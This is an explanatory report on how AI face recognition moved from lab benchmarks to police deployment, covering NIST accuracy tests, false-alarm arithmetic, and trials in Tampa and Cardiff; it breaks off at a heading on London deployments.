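# How Fast AI Visual Surveillance Moved from Lab Benchmarks to Mass Deployment

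## What would count as going from the lab to mass deployment?

AI visual surveillance is software that identifies, follows or describes people and vehicles in camera images. The cameras are much older than the software. London's Metropolitan Police set up temporary ones in Trafalgar Square in the 1960s, according to the UK Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025). For decades afterwards, a recording helped an investigation only if somebody watched it. Computer scientists also began work on matching faces in the 1960s, but their programs could not reliably search databases of millions of faces until the 2010s, after developers had rebuilt them around deep convolutional neural networks. These networks learn from large sets of labelled photographs what distinguishes one person from another.

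Police in China, Russia, Britain, the United States and many other countries now use such software, some in a handful of vans and others on cameras across whole cities. Measuring how fast that happened requires a start date and an end date, which depend on how we define the lab stage and mass deployment.

### What the software covers

The Home Office groups surveillance software by what it analyses. Biometric tools identify a person from the body, by face, voice or walk. Inferential tools use a person's movements to guess what they are doing or feeling. The ministry's example is a camera at a known suicide spot that alerts a police station when somebody paces there repeatedly. Object recognition finds things, such as a car, or a jacket of a particular colour in hundreds of hours of footage. In November 2026 the ministry announced in its *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*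 (2026) that it intends to bring biometrics, face recognition and similar technologies under a new statutory framework.

Licence plates are the easiest target, because a plate is a unique identifier in printed characters. A camera, usually infrared to work in poor light, photographs the plate. Software turns the picture into text and checks it against a list of stolen or uninsured vehicles. According to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a match produces an alert at a command centre, and dispatchers can send a patrol to stop the car.

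Following a person from camera to camera is a separate task called person re-identification. The software takes a picture of someone and searches other pictures for the same person, without needing a name. The best systems score close to the maximum on the standard benchmarks (fixed sets of test images with a scoring rule), according to *A review of Recent Techniques for Person Re-Identification* (2025). Systems that learn without labelled pairs of images generally do worse, and a city connecting new cameras seldom has such labels.

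Gait recognition, which identifies people by how they walk, is further behind. Even the model in *Learning A Unified Template for Gait Recognition* (2026), which beat earlier systems, ranked the right person first in only 64.8% of searches in the clothing part of one public test.

Faces are the main case for practical reasons, which the National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) sets out. A face is visible at a distance, and almost nobody can go about with it hidden, whereas a driver can leave the car at home, with some inconvenience. Governments already hold labelled photographs from passports, driving licences and arrests, so most faces in the United States are in some official database. Passport offices don't keep similar records of how people walk. The software is cheap to run and works on existing cameras and old recordings.

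### One face against one, one face against many

Face recognition software converts each face into a template, a string of numbers that represents its features. It then compares templates, not the photographs themselves, and gives each pair a similarity score. Templates are specific to each algorithm, so a police force that changes supplier has to process its whole photograph collection again.

Face verification, or one-to-one matching, checks whether two images show the same person, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. Face identification, or one-to-many matching, searches for one face in a database of many people, as police do. Identification is harder because each person added to the database is another possible lookalike.

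Police run these searches in two main ways. In a retrospective search, an officer searches a database using a stored image, such as a frame from a shop's security camera. Live face recognition checks passers-by against a watchlist of people the police want to find. Under British guidance, a force draws up the watchlist for each operation from a much larger collection of images. When a match score passes a set threshold, the system sends an alert, and an officer compares the two pictures before deciding whether to approach the person. A newer variant lets an officer photograph someone in the street and search from a phone.

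The number of adopters depends on whether retrospective or live facial recognition is counted. According to the government guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), every police force in England and Wales uses retrospective search, but only "at least 13" have used or are using the live kind. The Home Office's consultation, published the same day, put the live figure at ten, so even counts published on the same date can differ.

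### Misses and false alarms

Two error rates describe an identification system. Engineers abbreviate them as FNIR and FPIR, the false negative and false positive identification rates.

- Miss rate (FNIR): of the enrolled people who appear, the share whom the system fails to return.
- False alarm rate (FPIR): of the people who are not in the database, the share for whom the system returns a match anyway.

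With a higher match threshold, fewer innocent people set off an alert, but more wanted people go unnoticed. The false alarm rate and the miss rate don't mean much without each other, or without the size of the database.

Error rates also depend on how a system is used. An investigator with one photograph can set no threshold and look through the 50 closest candidates by eye, but a camera in a station needs a threshold to limit false alarms. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) reports tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that show the difference. In a database of 12 million people, one leading algorithm failed to rank the right person first in 0.45% of searches. With a threshold that held false alarms to 0.1%, the same algorithm missed the right person in 15.8% of searches. A vendor could truthfully advertise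 the 0.45% figure to a buyer who needs to know the 15.8% figure.

Misses are also hard to observe, because nobody knows which wanted people walked by undetected. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022), part of the official guidance for police in England and Wales, therefore tells forces to put officers or staff on a test watchlist, send them through the crowd and count the alerts.

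### A worked example

Suppose 50,000 people pass a camera and 10 of them are on the watchlist. The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022) explains miss rate and false alarm rate using round figures of 10% and 0.1%. At those rates, the system finds 9 of the 10 people on the watchlist and raises false alarms for about 50 of the other 49,990. About 15% of the alerts (9 of 59) are correct.

In general, if P people pass, L of them are on the list, m is the miss rate and f the false alarm rate, then

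share of alerts that are right = L(1 − m) / [L(1 − m) + (P − L)f]

The crowd outnumbers the wanted people in it so heavily that the false alarm rate, f, affects the result most. The system in the example just meets the College's advice to keep that rate at 0.1% or less in most settings, but more than five in six of its alerts point to the wrong person.

Better systems change the answer a good deal. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) gives measured rates for one current product. The laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, replayed video from five live police operations in 2022, during which 401 volunteers walked through the crowds, most of them ten times. It searched their faces against about 180,000 custody photographs and scaled down the number of false alarms to estimate results for smaller lists.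 Applying those rates to the same crowd of 50,000 gives the following results.

| Rates used | False alarm rate | Miss rate | False alarms | True alerts | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round figures | 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 50 | 9 | 15% |
| Threshold 50, list of 18,000 | 1 in 1,900 | 8% | 26 | 9 | 26% |
| Threshold 55, list of 18,000 | 1 in 5,700 | 11% | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| Threshold 60, list of 18,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 13% | 2 or 3 | 9 | 78% |
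| Threshold 55, list of 1,800 | 1 in 57,000 | 11% | 1 | 9 | 91% |

These numbers are rough because at threshold 55 the laboratory saw only seven false alerts, all from three volunteers, and the standard error is nearly as large as the rate. The volunteers were also told not to look down at their phones. The table does show how much the length of the watchlist matters. The College treats it as a smaller influence on false alerts than the size of the crowd, but under the laboratory's scaling rule the two matter equally. A watchlist ten times as long gives ten times as many false alerts, as long as the rate stays low.

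Real operations can look accurate or useless depending on the denominator used for the error rate. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 10 false alerts among more than three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025, a rate of 0.0003%. The same operations led to 962 arrests. The local news site South West Londoner reported from deployment records that the force's false alert rate fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. Those percentages make sense only as shares of alerts, not of faces, which is why the 2025 figure is more than a thousand times the force's 0.0003%.

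British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces at London railway stations and got one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). Big Brother Watch campaigns against the technology and called the trial a failure. The false alarm rate, the standard measure, was very low at about 1 in 330,000, but the only alert was wrong. Most likely, either hardly anyone on the watchlist passed the cameras or the system missed those who did, and we can't tell which from the published totals.

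A large deployment needs enough staff to check its false alerts. In *Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) Face Recognition of Non-Cooperative Subjects*, Grother, Quinn and Ngan (2017) assumed about 10,000 searches a day for each camera in a transport terminal. A network of 1,000 such cameras would run ten million searches a day, and at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, staff would have to dismiss 10,000 false alerts daily. The researchers therefore advised operators to tune a system so that it produces no more alerts than the available staff can check. They also warned that reviewers who almost never see a true match get bored.

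### Five milestones

Five events mark the way from laboratory to mass deployment.

1. A published benchmark result. Developers report a score on a public test. The best-known one for faces in the mid-2010s, Labeled Faces in the Wild, asks only for one-to-one verification and tolerates many false matches, and Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka judged it "an easy task".
2. An independent large-scale test. An outside body runs many developers' algorithms on images that they have not seen. NIST's 2018 evaluation covered 127 algorithms and a main set of 26.6 million photographs.
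3. First live police use. A force checks passers-by against a real watchlist. One weekend is enough, so this event is fairly easy to date and says little about spread.
4. City scale, which means routine use across most of a city's public cameras.
5. National scale, which means routine use in most regions of a country.

The milestones can happen in a different order. British police first used live recognition at London's Notting Hill Carnival in August 2016, according to a summary of Computer Weekly's *Home Office launches police facial recognition consultation*. That was more than two years before NIST published its 2018 results. The last two milestones also don't have a single date for each country, because retrospective search can reach national scale long before live recognition does, as it has in England and Wales.

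### Where to start and stop the clock

The lag can reasonably be measured from three starting points. In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto won the ImageNet contest, a test of recognising objects in photographs, and drew the field towards deep learning. In April 2014 the journal *Science* ran the headline "Face Recognition Algorithm Finally Beats Humans". In November 2018 NIST gave buyers independent evidence of how face recognition performed on databases of millions of photographs. The 2016 carnival came nearly four years after the first date, 28 months after the second and 27 months before the third. The 2012 date suits the question of how long a new method takes to become a police tool, 2014 suits a forecaster watching published scores, and 2018 suits a question about cautious buyers.

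The end of the interval can shift just as much, depending on whether it is marked by purchase, installation or daily use, and official announcements tend to blur these stages. Contracts and tenders are evidence of a purchase, which shows that a government decided to spend money. Camera counts are evidence of installation at most, and an installed camera may only be recording, with no recognition software running. Daily use means that the system routinely searches faces and staff act on the results. Only search logs, alert totals, staffing records, court cases or arrests can establish daily use.

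In Britain, these thresholds are years apart. Police have had a national retrospective search tool since 2014 and now run over 25,000 searches a month on it, but the launch date does not establish when searching became routine. The government rolled out ten live recognition vans in August 2025, but that figure measures equipment rather than use. Counting from 2014, Britain took about two years to reach first live use. After eleven years, it had still not reached live use in most regions. At the end of 2025, the higher of the two official counts was 13 forces, under a third of the 43 territorial forces in England and Wales.

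## When did face recognition become accurate, and how soon did products follow?

Face recognition became accurate at different times for different uses. By 2006 the best programs could nearly always tell whether two good frontal photographs showed the same person. By 2010 they could find the right mugshot (a police arrest photograph) in a large database in about 95% of searches, which is good enough for a detective willing to look through a list of candidates. Live recognition needs a strict match threshold, and with one, the best systems of 2018 missed at least one person in ten when the database held 12 million people. By then several companies already had police customers.

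### The first forty years

Woodrow Bledsoe, an American mathematician, built the first partly automatic face recognition system in 1964 and 1965 with Helen Chan and Charles Bisson. An operator marked points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth on about 40 photographs an hour. The computer calculated 20 distances between the points, such as the width of the mouth, and listed the stored faces with the most similar distances. Bledsoe found that two pictures of the same person matched badly if the head had turned between them.

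According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, Takeo Kanade's doctoral thesis of about 50 years ago described the first fully automatic system, which found facial landmarks without a human operator but still compared their positions. From the late 1990s, researchers increasingly let programs learn which features to compare by training them on sets of face photographs.

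Each laboratory tested on its own small collection of pictures, so nobody could compare results. In 1993 the US Department of Defense started the FERET programme to fix this. Over the next few years, the programme photographed 1,199 people and ran common tests. NIST and its partners then tested commercial products in 2000, 2002 and 2006. With false matches held to 0.1%, the best systems failed to match 79% of genuine pairs in 1993, 54% in 1997, 20% in 2002 and 1% in 2006, although the 2006 figure came from sharper pictures.

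These were one-to-one comparisons of carefully posed photographs. The 2002 test also included searches among 37,437 people, in which the best system ranked the right person first 73% of the time. It verified about 90% of people photographed indoors but only about half of those photographed outdoors.

By then, the police in Tampa, Florida, had tried face recognition on crowds, which is much harder. At the Super Bowl in January 2001, software compared tens of thousands of spectators filmed by stadium cameras with about 1,700 photographs. It flagged 19 people, and the police arrested none of them. That June the city connected 36 cameras in Ybor City, a nightlife district, to software from the company Visionics. The American Civil Liberties Union obtained the police logs from the first weeks and found only false matches, some of which paired a man with a woman. Tampa stopped using the system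 in August 2003, after it had led to no arrests.

Face recognition software worked on the posed portraits it was designed for, but the outdoor results of 2002 showed how quickly it got worse on other photographs. Suppliers and many officials had believed it would also pick faces out of a crowd, and the attacks of September 2001 made buyers keener to believe this. After Tampa, the common view was that the technology did not work, which was not quite right either.

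### How a deep network recognises a face

In the talk *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026), the NIST scientist who leads the agency's tests, describes the sequence of steps that modern systems share.

1. Detect. The software finds the face in the picture and cuts it out.
2. Align. It locates points such as the eyes and nose, then turns and scales the cut-out so that those points land in nearly the same place for every face.
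3. Extract. A neural network passes the pixels through many layers of arithmetic and puts out a list of numbers of fixed length, often 128 or 512. This list is the template.
4. Compare. The software measures how far apart two templates are. If the distance is below a chosen threshold, it reports a match.

None of the numbers stands for anything as simple as the width of a nose. Only the distances between lists matter. For templates x and y the usual distance is

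d(x, y) = √[(x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … ]

If templates had three numbers instead of 128, one photograph might give (0.6, 0.8, 0), a second (0.8, 0.6, 0) and a third (0, 0.6, 0.8). The first two are 0.28 apart, and the first and third are 1.02 apart. With a threshold of 0.6, the software would treat the first two photographs as the same person and the third as someone else.

To search a database, the software repeats step 4 for each stored template, or uses an index to skip most of them. NIST (2019) found templates ranging from under 100 bytes to more than four kilobytes, so templates for 12 million people take up about 1 to 50 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary server.

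The network learns a general way of describing faces, so it can compare people who were absent from its training photographs. This lets the technology spread faster, because a police force doesn't have to train anything. The force loads its own photographs, the software turns them into templates, and searching can begin. But, as NIST points out, installed software stays the same until somebody pays for an upgrade, so a force can go on using an old algorithm for years after better ones reach the market.

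### What larger training sets and better objectives added

Developers train a network on pairs or groups of labelled photographs by making small changes to its parameters, the tens of millions of numbers that control its output. The changes bring templates of the same person closer together and push templates of different people apart.

Early deep-learning work used many pictures of roughly 10,000 people, and later work used pictures of around ten million, according to Grother and colleagues. Most of the pictures came from the internet. One widely used academic set, MS-Celeb-1M, has ten million images of about 100,000 public figures. Google and Meta could also use photographs that their users had uploaded and labelled, possibly more than 100 million of them, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Variety matters because a network trained on pictures of the same person at different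 ages and in different light learns to ignore those differences.

Researchers also changed the training task. Facebook trained DeepFace (2014) to sort 4.4 million photographs into about 4,000 named people, then discarded the final sorting layer and used the numbers from the layer before it as the template. This worked well, but the training optimized the network to tell those 4,000 people apart, and useful distances between the templates of other people were a by-product.

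Google's FaceNet (2015) trained on the distances directly. The developers took photographs three at a time: an anchor a, another photograph p of the same person, and a photograph n of somebody else. Training pushed the network towards

d(a, p)² + α < d(a, n)²

where α is a margin, set at 0.2. In words, the stranger has to be further away than the second photograph of the same person, with some room to spare. Most random threes satisfy this early on and teach the network nothing, so the developers picked out hard cases in which the stranger was nearly as close. Later methods such as ArcFace went back to sorting photographs by person but added a margin there too. The network gets credit only if a photograph lies clearly nearer to its own person's typical template than to anybody else's.

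In FaceNet's experiments, increasing the training set from 2.6 million to 26 million images raised the share of genuine pairs accepted, at a false match rate of 0.1%, from about 76% to 85%. Another tenfold increase added only about one percentage point. A start-up without Google's photo collection could therefore get most of the benefit of more data if it could gather tens of millions of images.

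### Human-level scores on an easy test

In 2007, the University of Massachusetts released Labeled Faces in the Wild, the benchmark that made these systems well known. It has 13,233 photographs from Yahoo news stories. The standard test uses 6,000 pairs of photographs, half showing the same person and half showing two different people. The score is the share of pairs that the software correctly labels as the same person or different people.

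DeepFace scored 97.35% in March 2014, and people looking at the same kind of pairs scored 97.53%. In April, when the *Science* headline about beating humans appeared, Chaochao Lu and Xiaoou Tang of the Chinese University of Hong Kong reported 98.52% with a method that was not a deep network. FaceNet reached 99.63% the following year, leaving hardly any room to improve. These scores amount to about 159 mistakes in 6,000 pairs for DeepFace, 148 for people and 22 for FaceNet.

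The benchmark's tolerance of false matches, one reason Grother and colleagues called it easy, makes it very different from police work. With only 3,000 pairs of different people, it can't measure a false match rate much below 1 in 3,000. A police search makes one comparison for each person in the database. By a rough calculation that treats the comparisons as independent, limiting false alarms to 0.1% of searches in a database of 12 million requires a false match rate of about 1 in 12 billion. That is about four million times lower than the benchmark can measure.

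The photographs were also easy for the software, since press photographers had taken most of them and most of the subjects were well known. Men appear in 77.5% of the images.

Developers knew that a high benchmark score did not guarantee similar accuracy in practice. In early 2015, researchers at Megvii, a Beijing company, reported 99.50% accuracy on the benchmark. In the same paper, they reported that the system accepted only about 66% of genuine pairs in photographs from a Chinese identity check, with false matches held to 1 in 100,000.

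The benchmark did show, more than three years before NIST's next mugshot results, that deep networks were replacing the older methods. But it was a poor guide to how well a police system would work.

### NIST's repeated test on 1.6 million people

NIST offers the cleanest before-and-after comparison. In April 2014 it reported on algorithms that developers had submitted in October 2013, and in 2018 Grother and colleagues repeated the test exactly, again searching mugshots against 1.6 million people. The table gives the best algorithm at each date on each measure.

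| Miss rate, 1.6 million people | October 2013 | June 2018 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right person not in the top 20 | 2.9% | 0.15% | 19 times |
| Right person not ranked first | 4.1% | 0.23% | 18 times |
| Right person missed, false alarms held to 0.1% | 9.7% (NEC) | 1.6% (Yitu) | 6 times |

The widely repeated claim that face recognition got 20 times better comes from the first two rows, which apply to an investigator reading a list of candidates. The last row is closer to what a watchlist needs, and it shows a gain a third as large.

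Over these 56 months, the rank-one miss rate halved about every 13 or 14 months, while the miss rate at the strict threshold halved about every 21 or 22 months. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the long-run pattern over several decades is a halving roughly every two years. The strict-threshold rate matters most for surveillance, and it improved only a little faster in the deep-learning years than the long-run trend.

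Progress was slower between 2010 and 2013, when NEC, a Japanese electronics company, cut its misses by about 30% and other active developers cut theirs by around 10%. NIST (2018) put the share of failed searches at 5% in 2010, 4% in 2014 and 0.2% in 2018, and attributed the improvement to convolutional neural networks, which every leading algorithm used by then. By 2018, at least 28 developers had beaten the best algorithm of late 2013. But error rates in the same scenario still ranged from a few tenths of a percent to over 50%, so a buyer who chose badly in 2018 could end up with a product worse than the best one of 2013.

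A larger database made the strict test harder. With 12 million people in the database and false alarms held to 0.1%, the three best results that Grother and colleagues highlight were miss rates of 10.7% for the Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology, a Chinese state research body; 12.4% for Yitu, a Shanghai company; and 15.8% for Microsoft. Microsoft led at ranking the right person first, so the best algorithm for ranking candidates isn't necessarily the best for raising alarms.

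In most of these misses, the software ranked the right person first, but the score was too low to pass the threshold because the photograph was poor, the person had aged or a lookalike scored nearly as well. For at least 10% of images, the scores alone could not separate true matches from false ones, so a human had to review them. All of these results came from comparing mugshots with other mugshots.

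### NIST results from late 2018 to 2026

Developers submitted another round of algorithms in October 2018, and NIST found that the share of images needing human judgement had dropped to about 5%. A few algorithms could match a side view to a frontal photograph about as well as the best programs of 2010 had matched two frontal ones. The algorithm with the lowest miss rate failed in 58 of 154,549 searches of a database of 640,000 people, with 50 candidates allowed per search. NIST staff found that some of the remaining failures involved people with bruises or bandages, while others were mistakes in the data, such as a face printed on a T-shirt or a picture of an object rather than a face.

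NIST (2021) reports that cleaning up such images that year lowered every algorithm's miss rate. NIST's public ranking also moved to a looser false alarm rate of 0.3%, according to Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score in half of latest NIST 1:N*. The later figures therefore aren't exactly comparable with those from 2018.

With 12 million people in the mugshot database, the leading miss rates since then are as follows.

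- February 2023: 0.12%, by the French company Idemia, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*.
- 2025: 0.07%, by NEC, according to Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*.
- March 2026: 0.06%, according to NEC (2026).

In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had taken first place in all the mugshot tests, but gave no miss rates.

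Most of the fall from 10.7% to 0.06% is probably genuine progress. Removing faulty images from the test explains little of it. NIST calculated in 2018 what its results would be without those images, and for the 12-million search at the strict threshold the correction was only 0.2 percentage points. The false alarm rate is three times looser, which must explain some of the drop but is unlikely to explain one of more than a hundredfold. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the miss rate on the smaller database of 1.6 million fell by a factor of five between 2020 and 2025, to 0.05% at the looser setting. That implies about 0.25% in 2020, so much of the improvement from the 1.6% of June 2018 came within two years.

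Accuracy on mugshots now improves slowly because few errors remain. After February 2023, the error rate for searches of a database of 12 million entries took about three years to halve. Some of the remaining errors come from the database rather than the software, because a few people are listed under two identities.

Grother illustrates the change with two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, and one gave the pair a similarity score that 48% of pairs of strangers would reach. Two algorithms from 2024 and 2025 gave scores that fewer than one in two million pairs of strangers would reach. Grother also put his own 2004 portrait into a database with 12 million other people and searched for himself using later snapshots. Leading algorithms from about 2023 found him in sunglasses, in shadow and with his head turned 60 degrees. By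 2026, leading algorithms could find him in full profile.

He says face search will succeed every time if the algorithm is recent and among the best, the person is in the database, the stored photograph is not too old, and the image is of reasonable quality and has not been manipulated. It still cannot tell identical twins apart. Most of its other failures come from very poor pictures, long gaps between photographs, injuries and children's faces.

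Lower image quality makes face recognition less accurate even when people cooperate, and street cameras make it harder still. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the best mugshot system's miss rate rose about 18-fold, to roughly one search in 30, when it searched visa photographs using pictures from an airport-style kiosk.

Averages also don't show how much error rates differ between groups of people. In NIST's one-to-one tests, the top system of March 2025 wrongly matched West African women over 65 at a rate of about one in 50, roughly 358 times the rate for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 (about one in 15,000). That ratio partly reflects small samples, and the chief scientist of one leading supplier told the federation's researchers that in practice the racial difference is nearer 1.5 times. But across the ten best systems, the rate for West Africans was about 23 times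 the rate for Eastern Europeans. Using a single threshold for a whole city will produce far more false alarms for some residents than for others.

### From papers to patents

Patents are one way to trace research into products. In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline*, Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues (2023) examined papers published from 1990 to 2020 at CVPR, the main computer vision conference. They linked more than 19,000 of these papers to more than 23,000 patents that cited them, and counted a patent as a surveillance patent if it contained any word from a list of indicators.

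Of the 664 papers from the 1990s that led to patents, half led to at least one surveillance patent, compared with 79% of 2,327 papers from the 2010s. The number of papers leading to surveillance patents therefore rose more than fivefold, from about 330 to about 1,840. Most of the rise came from a 3.5-fold increase in the number of papers that led to any patent. The share of those papers that led to surveillance patents also rose, by a factor of about 1.6.

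The researchers define surveillance very broadly, as any technology that gathers data about people. Their keywords include "surveillance", "facial recognition" and "pedestrian", but also "ad", "hand", "man", "office" and "recommend", so a patent for controlling a video game by waving would count. They checked ten random patents for each word and dropped the unreliable words. They regard their word counts as a lower bound, because they could search only the abstract for a small number of patents. Their citation data also misses about a fifth of the links between papers and patents. Calling the counts a lower bound is fair under their definition, but the figures are more likely too high for police surveillance in the everyday sense. They also read 100 papers and 100 patents closely and found that 68% dealt with human bodies or body parts.

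Kalluri and colleagues estimate that a patent comes three to four years after the paper it builds on. The estimate comes from research on nanotechnology, but it fits their own data, in which the number of papers with patents fell by nearly half for 2018, four years before their analysis. By that estimate, patents building on DeepFace would have come out in 2017 or 2018. Companies were selling face recognition to police before then, so patents in this field lag behind products.

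### Where the research came from

*Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations* (Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham, 2022), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), counted English-language papers from 2015 to 2019 on six tasks: face recognition, person re-identification, action recognition, emotion recognition, crowd counting and the detection of faked faces. It used a language model to identify them and found about 14,000 among 260,000 papers on computer vision, or 5.5%.

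| Country | Papers with at least one author there | Count with shared papers divided |
|---|---|---|
| China | 6,293 | 5,600 |
| United States | 1,894 | 1,326 |
| India | 1,681 | 1,596 |
| United Kingdom | 751 | 483 |
| Australia | 496 | 319 |
| South Korea | 457 | 390 |
| France | 395 | 272 |
| Japan | 387 | 300 |
| Italy | 307 | 218 |
| Germany | 304 | 236 |

China's share of the world's surveillance papers rose from 36% in 2015 to 42% in 2019. China published more on surveillance mainly because it published more on computer vision. About 6% of Chinese computer vision papers dealt with surveillance tasks, close to the world average, compared with 4% in the United States and 7% to 8% in India, Southeast Asia and the Middle East.

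Newer tasks such as person re-identification are the exception. The number of papers on it grew from 150 in 2015 to almost 600 in 2019, and Chinese researchers wrote 56% of the papers published over that period. The task is obviously useful for a network of street cameras but not for unlocking a phone.

The counts leave out papers in Chinese, classified work and unpublished company research, so they probably understate China's share. They also measure research activity, not quality or use. Acharya and colleagues point out that a country can adopt methods published elsewhere. The most influential advances of 2014 and 2015 came largely from American companies, which published them openly.

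### Four companies and their first police customers

Four young companies turned this research into police products. Three were Chinese and one was Russian.

Yin Qi and two fellow students from Tsinghua University founded Megvii in Beijing in 2011, before the 2012 ImageNet result. Its Face++ service let other companies' software recognise faces over the internet, and payment apps became important customers. Chinese police were using its software by 2016. Yitu began in Shanghai in 2012. Police in nearby Suzhou were among its earliest customers and reportedly used its technology to recognise vehicles before faces.

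Xiaoou Tang, whose group had reported the 98.52% score in April 2014, helped found SenseTime in Hong Kong that October. The company had police customers in mainland China by 2017. First contracts with Chinese police are hard to date exactly because neither side had much reason to announce them, so the dates given here are the latest possible ones.

NtechLab shows how quickly a small team could move. Artem Kukharenko and Alexander Kabakov founded the company in Moscow in 2015. Late that year, it beat Google's entry in part of MegaFace, a new contest in which software had to find the right face among a million others. The contest scored only whether the software ranked the right face first. In February 2016, NtechLab released FindFace, which let anybody photograph a stranger and search for that person's profile on VKontakte, Russia's main social network. In 2017, Moscow's city government was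 testing NtechLab's software on street cameras.

FindFace came out 23 months after DeepFace and less than a year after FaceNet. Megvii and Yitu fit less easily into a sequence from benchmark to product, because both companies existed before either paper. Their founders already had software and customers, and could switch to better recognition methods as they appeared. Police who bought from these companies before late 2018 had no public NIST figures on how the new networks performed in searches of millions of mugshots.

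## Did the benchmark scores hold up in the street?

The benchmark scores did not hold up at first. In June 2017, two years after FaceNet came close to a perfect score on Labeled Faces in the Wild, South Wales Police ran live recognition at a football final in Cardiff, and operators confirmed only 3% of the alerts as correct. In the summer of 2022, newer software from the same supplier found 89% of the volunteers who walked past police cameras, with about one false alarm for every 6,000 people. The improvement came partly from better algorithms and partly from police setting stricter thresholds and no longer loading poor photographs into their watchlists.

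### Why a passer-by is harder than a mugshot

Shoppers walking down a street don't stand still in even light and face the camera, as people do for a mugshot, so the software first has to find their faces. In NIST's 2017 video evaluation, Grother and colleagues ran the competing programs on the same 20 hours of footage from a transport terminal. Some reported 8 faces a minute and others 150, while the more accurate ones reported 10 to 15. The software must then follow each face from frame to frame while movement blurs it, other people walk in front of it, and video compression removes more detail.

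Faces farther from the camera also show less detail, which engineers measure in pixels between the eyes. The custody photographs in a National Physical Laboratory test averaged about 130 pixels, Mansfield (2023) reports in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*. The live system accepted faces with as few as 60 pixels in London and 40 in Cardiff.

Cameras usually film faces from above. At a sports arena, NIST compared cameras mounted at 1.83 and 2.44 metres. The higher position raised the best algorithm's miss rate from 13% to 15%, and another company's from 43% to 63%. *An Evaluation of South Wales Police's Use of Automated Facial Recognition* (Davies, Innes and Dawson, 2018) found that faces also became harder to detect as daylight faded, because the police cameras increased their sensitivity, which made the picture grainier.

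The photograph on the watchlist may also be years old. In the 2018 mugshot tests, Grother and colleagues searched for 3.1 million adults using later pictures of them. Microsoft's algorithm failed to rank the right person first in 0.3% of searches when the pictures were taken two years apart, and in 1.6% when they were taken 18 years apart. For an algorithm from NEC, which supplied both British forces discussed below, the figures were 2% and 12%.

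Finally, almost no one who passes a police camera is on the watchlist. Most academic papers of the time tested only searches for people who were in the database, so they never measured false alarms. The 2017 video evaluation found that some developers had built for the same easy case, and their programs ranked candidates well but did far worse once NIST imposed a strict threshold.

### NIST's video test

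Sixteen suppliers sent 36 algorithms to NIST in December 2015, about 20 months after the "beats humans" headline. NIST filmed or obtained seven sets of video, most of them from fixed cameras watching people who were not trying to be recognised, and searched six of the sets against portrait photographs. The table gives the best algorithm's miss rate in two scenes, a passenger gate that kept people close to a camera and a terminal where professional cameras hung from the ceiling.

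| Scene and task | 480 people in database | 48,000 people in database |
|---|---|---|
| Gate, right person not ranked first | 1% | 4% |
| Gate, with a threshold to limit false alarms | 6% | 18% |
| Terminal, right person not ranked first | 14% | 26% |
| Terminal, threshold allowing 10 false alarms in 20 hours | 20% | 35% |

NEC's algorithm was the most accurate in the terminal and in most other scenes, and many rivals were far behind. With ceiling cameras, miss rates ranged from 20% to over 90%, even among experienced developers. Grother and colleagues concluded that high accuracy required one of the few good algorithms, a site designed for the purpose, a small and well-kept database, and field tests. They added that any system would miss some people because they were looking at their phones or standing behind someone taller.

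In its 2018 evaluation, NIST searched 90,000 faces cropped from surveillance-style clips against mugshots. This was closer to police work than matching one mugshot to another, but it did not test following people through video, which NIST treated as a separate subject.

### Cardiff, 2017 and 2018

South Wales Police began with a difficult test, the Champions League final, one of the largest sporting events of the year. The force ran the system for four days with 1,200 people on its watchlists. Davies and colleagues, who observed the deployments for Cardiff University, counted 2,632 alerts. Operators judged 78 of them correct, and the police made one arrest.

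Privacy International's *Facial recognition spreads in Wales despite 92% false positive rate* quotes the force's own figures of 2,297 false alerts out of 2,470, with 170,000 people arriving in the city. The two counts differ, but in both, at most about 7% of alerts were correct. If all 170,000 people passed a camera, roughly one in 74 set off a false alarm, about 13 times the limit the College of Policing now advises.

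Several things had gone wrong. NEC had recommended a match threshold of 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, which turned out to be too low. Some watchlist pictures came from social media or surveillance and showed people smiling, squinting or turning their heads. Officers who were used to ordinary security cameras kept the view wide, but the software needed close-ups. The computers froze when crowds filled the frame, and the force eventually cut the maximum load from 300 faces a second to 50.

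The force then raised the threshold to between 0.57 and 0.60, accepted only good custody photographs and, in October 2017, installed a newer NEC algorithm. Operators confirmed 94 of 2,710 alerts (3%) under the old algorithm and 38 of 146 (26%) under the new one. The share reached 46% at the Six Nations rugby matches in early 2018.

The new algorithm was probably not the only reason alerts became more accurate. At an Elvis festival before the upgrade, with a threshold of 0.60 and a small crowd, 11 of 18 alerts were correct. Fewer alerts also meant fewer correct ones, and operators thought the number at that festival was very low. Nobody knew how many wanted people had walked past undetected. A small trial with enrolled volunteers suggested that the improved system recognised at least 76% of them, which Davies and colleagues called a very rudimentary indication.

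Retrospective search had a different problem, which was poor picture quality. Of 1,524 requests that the force's investigators made with the new algorithm, the system rejected 68% because the picture was too poor to search. Operators confirmed a possible match in 22%. Benchmarks rarely count rejected requests.

### London, 2016 to 2019

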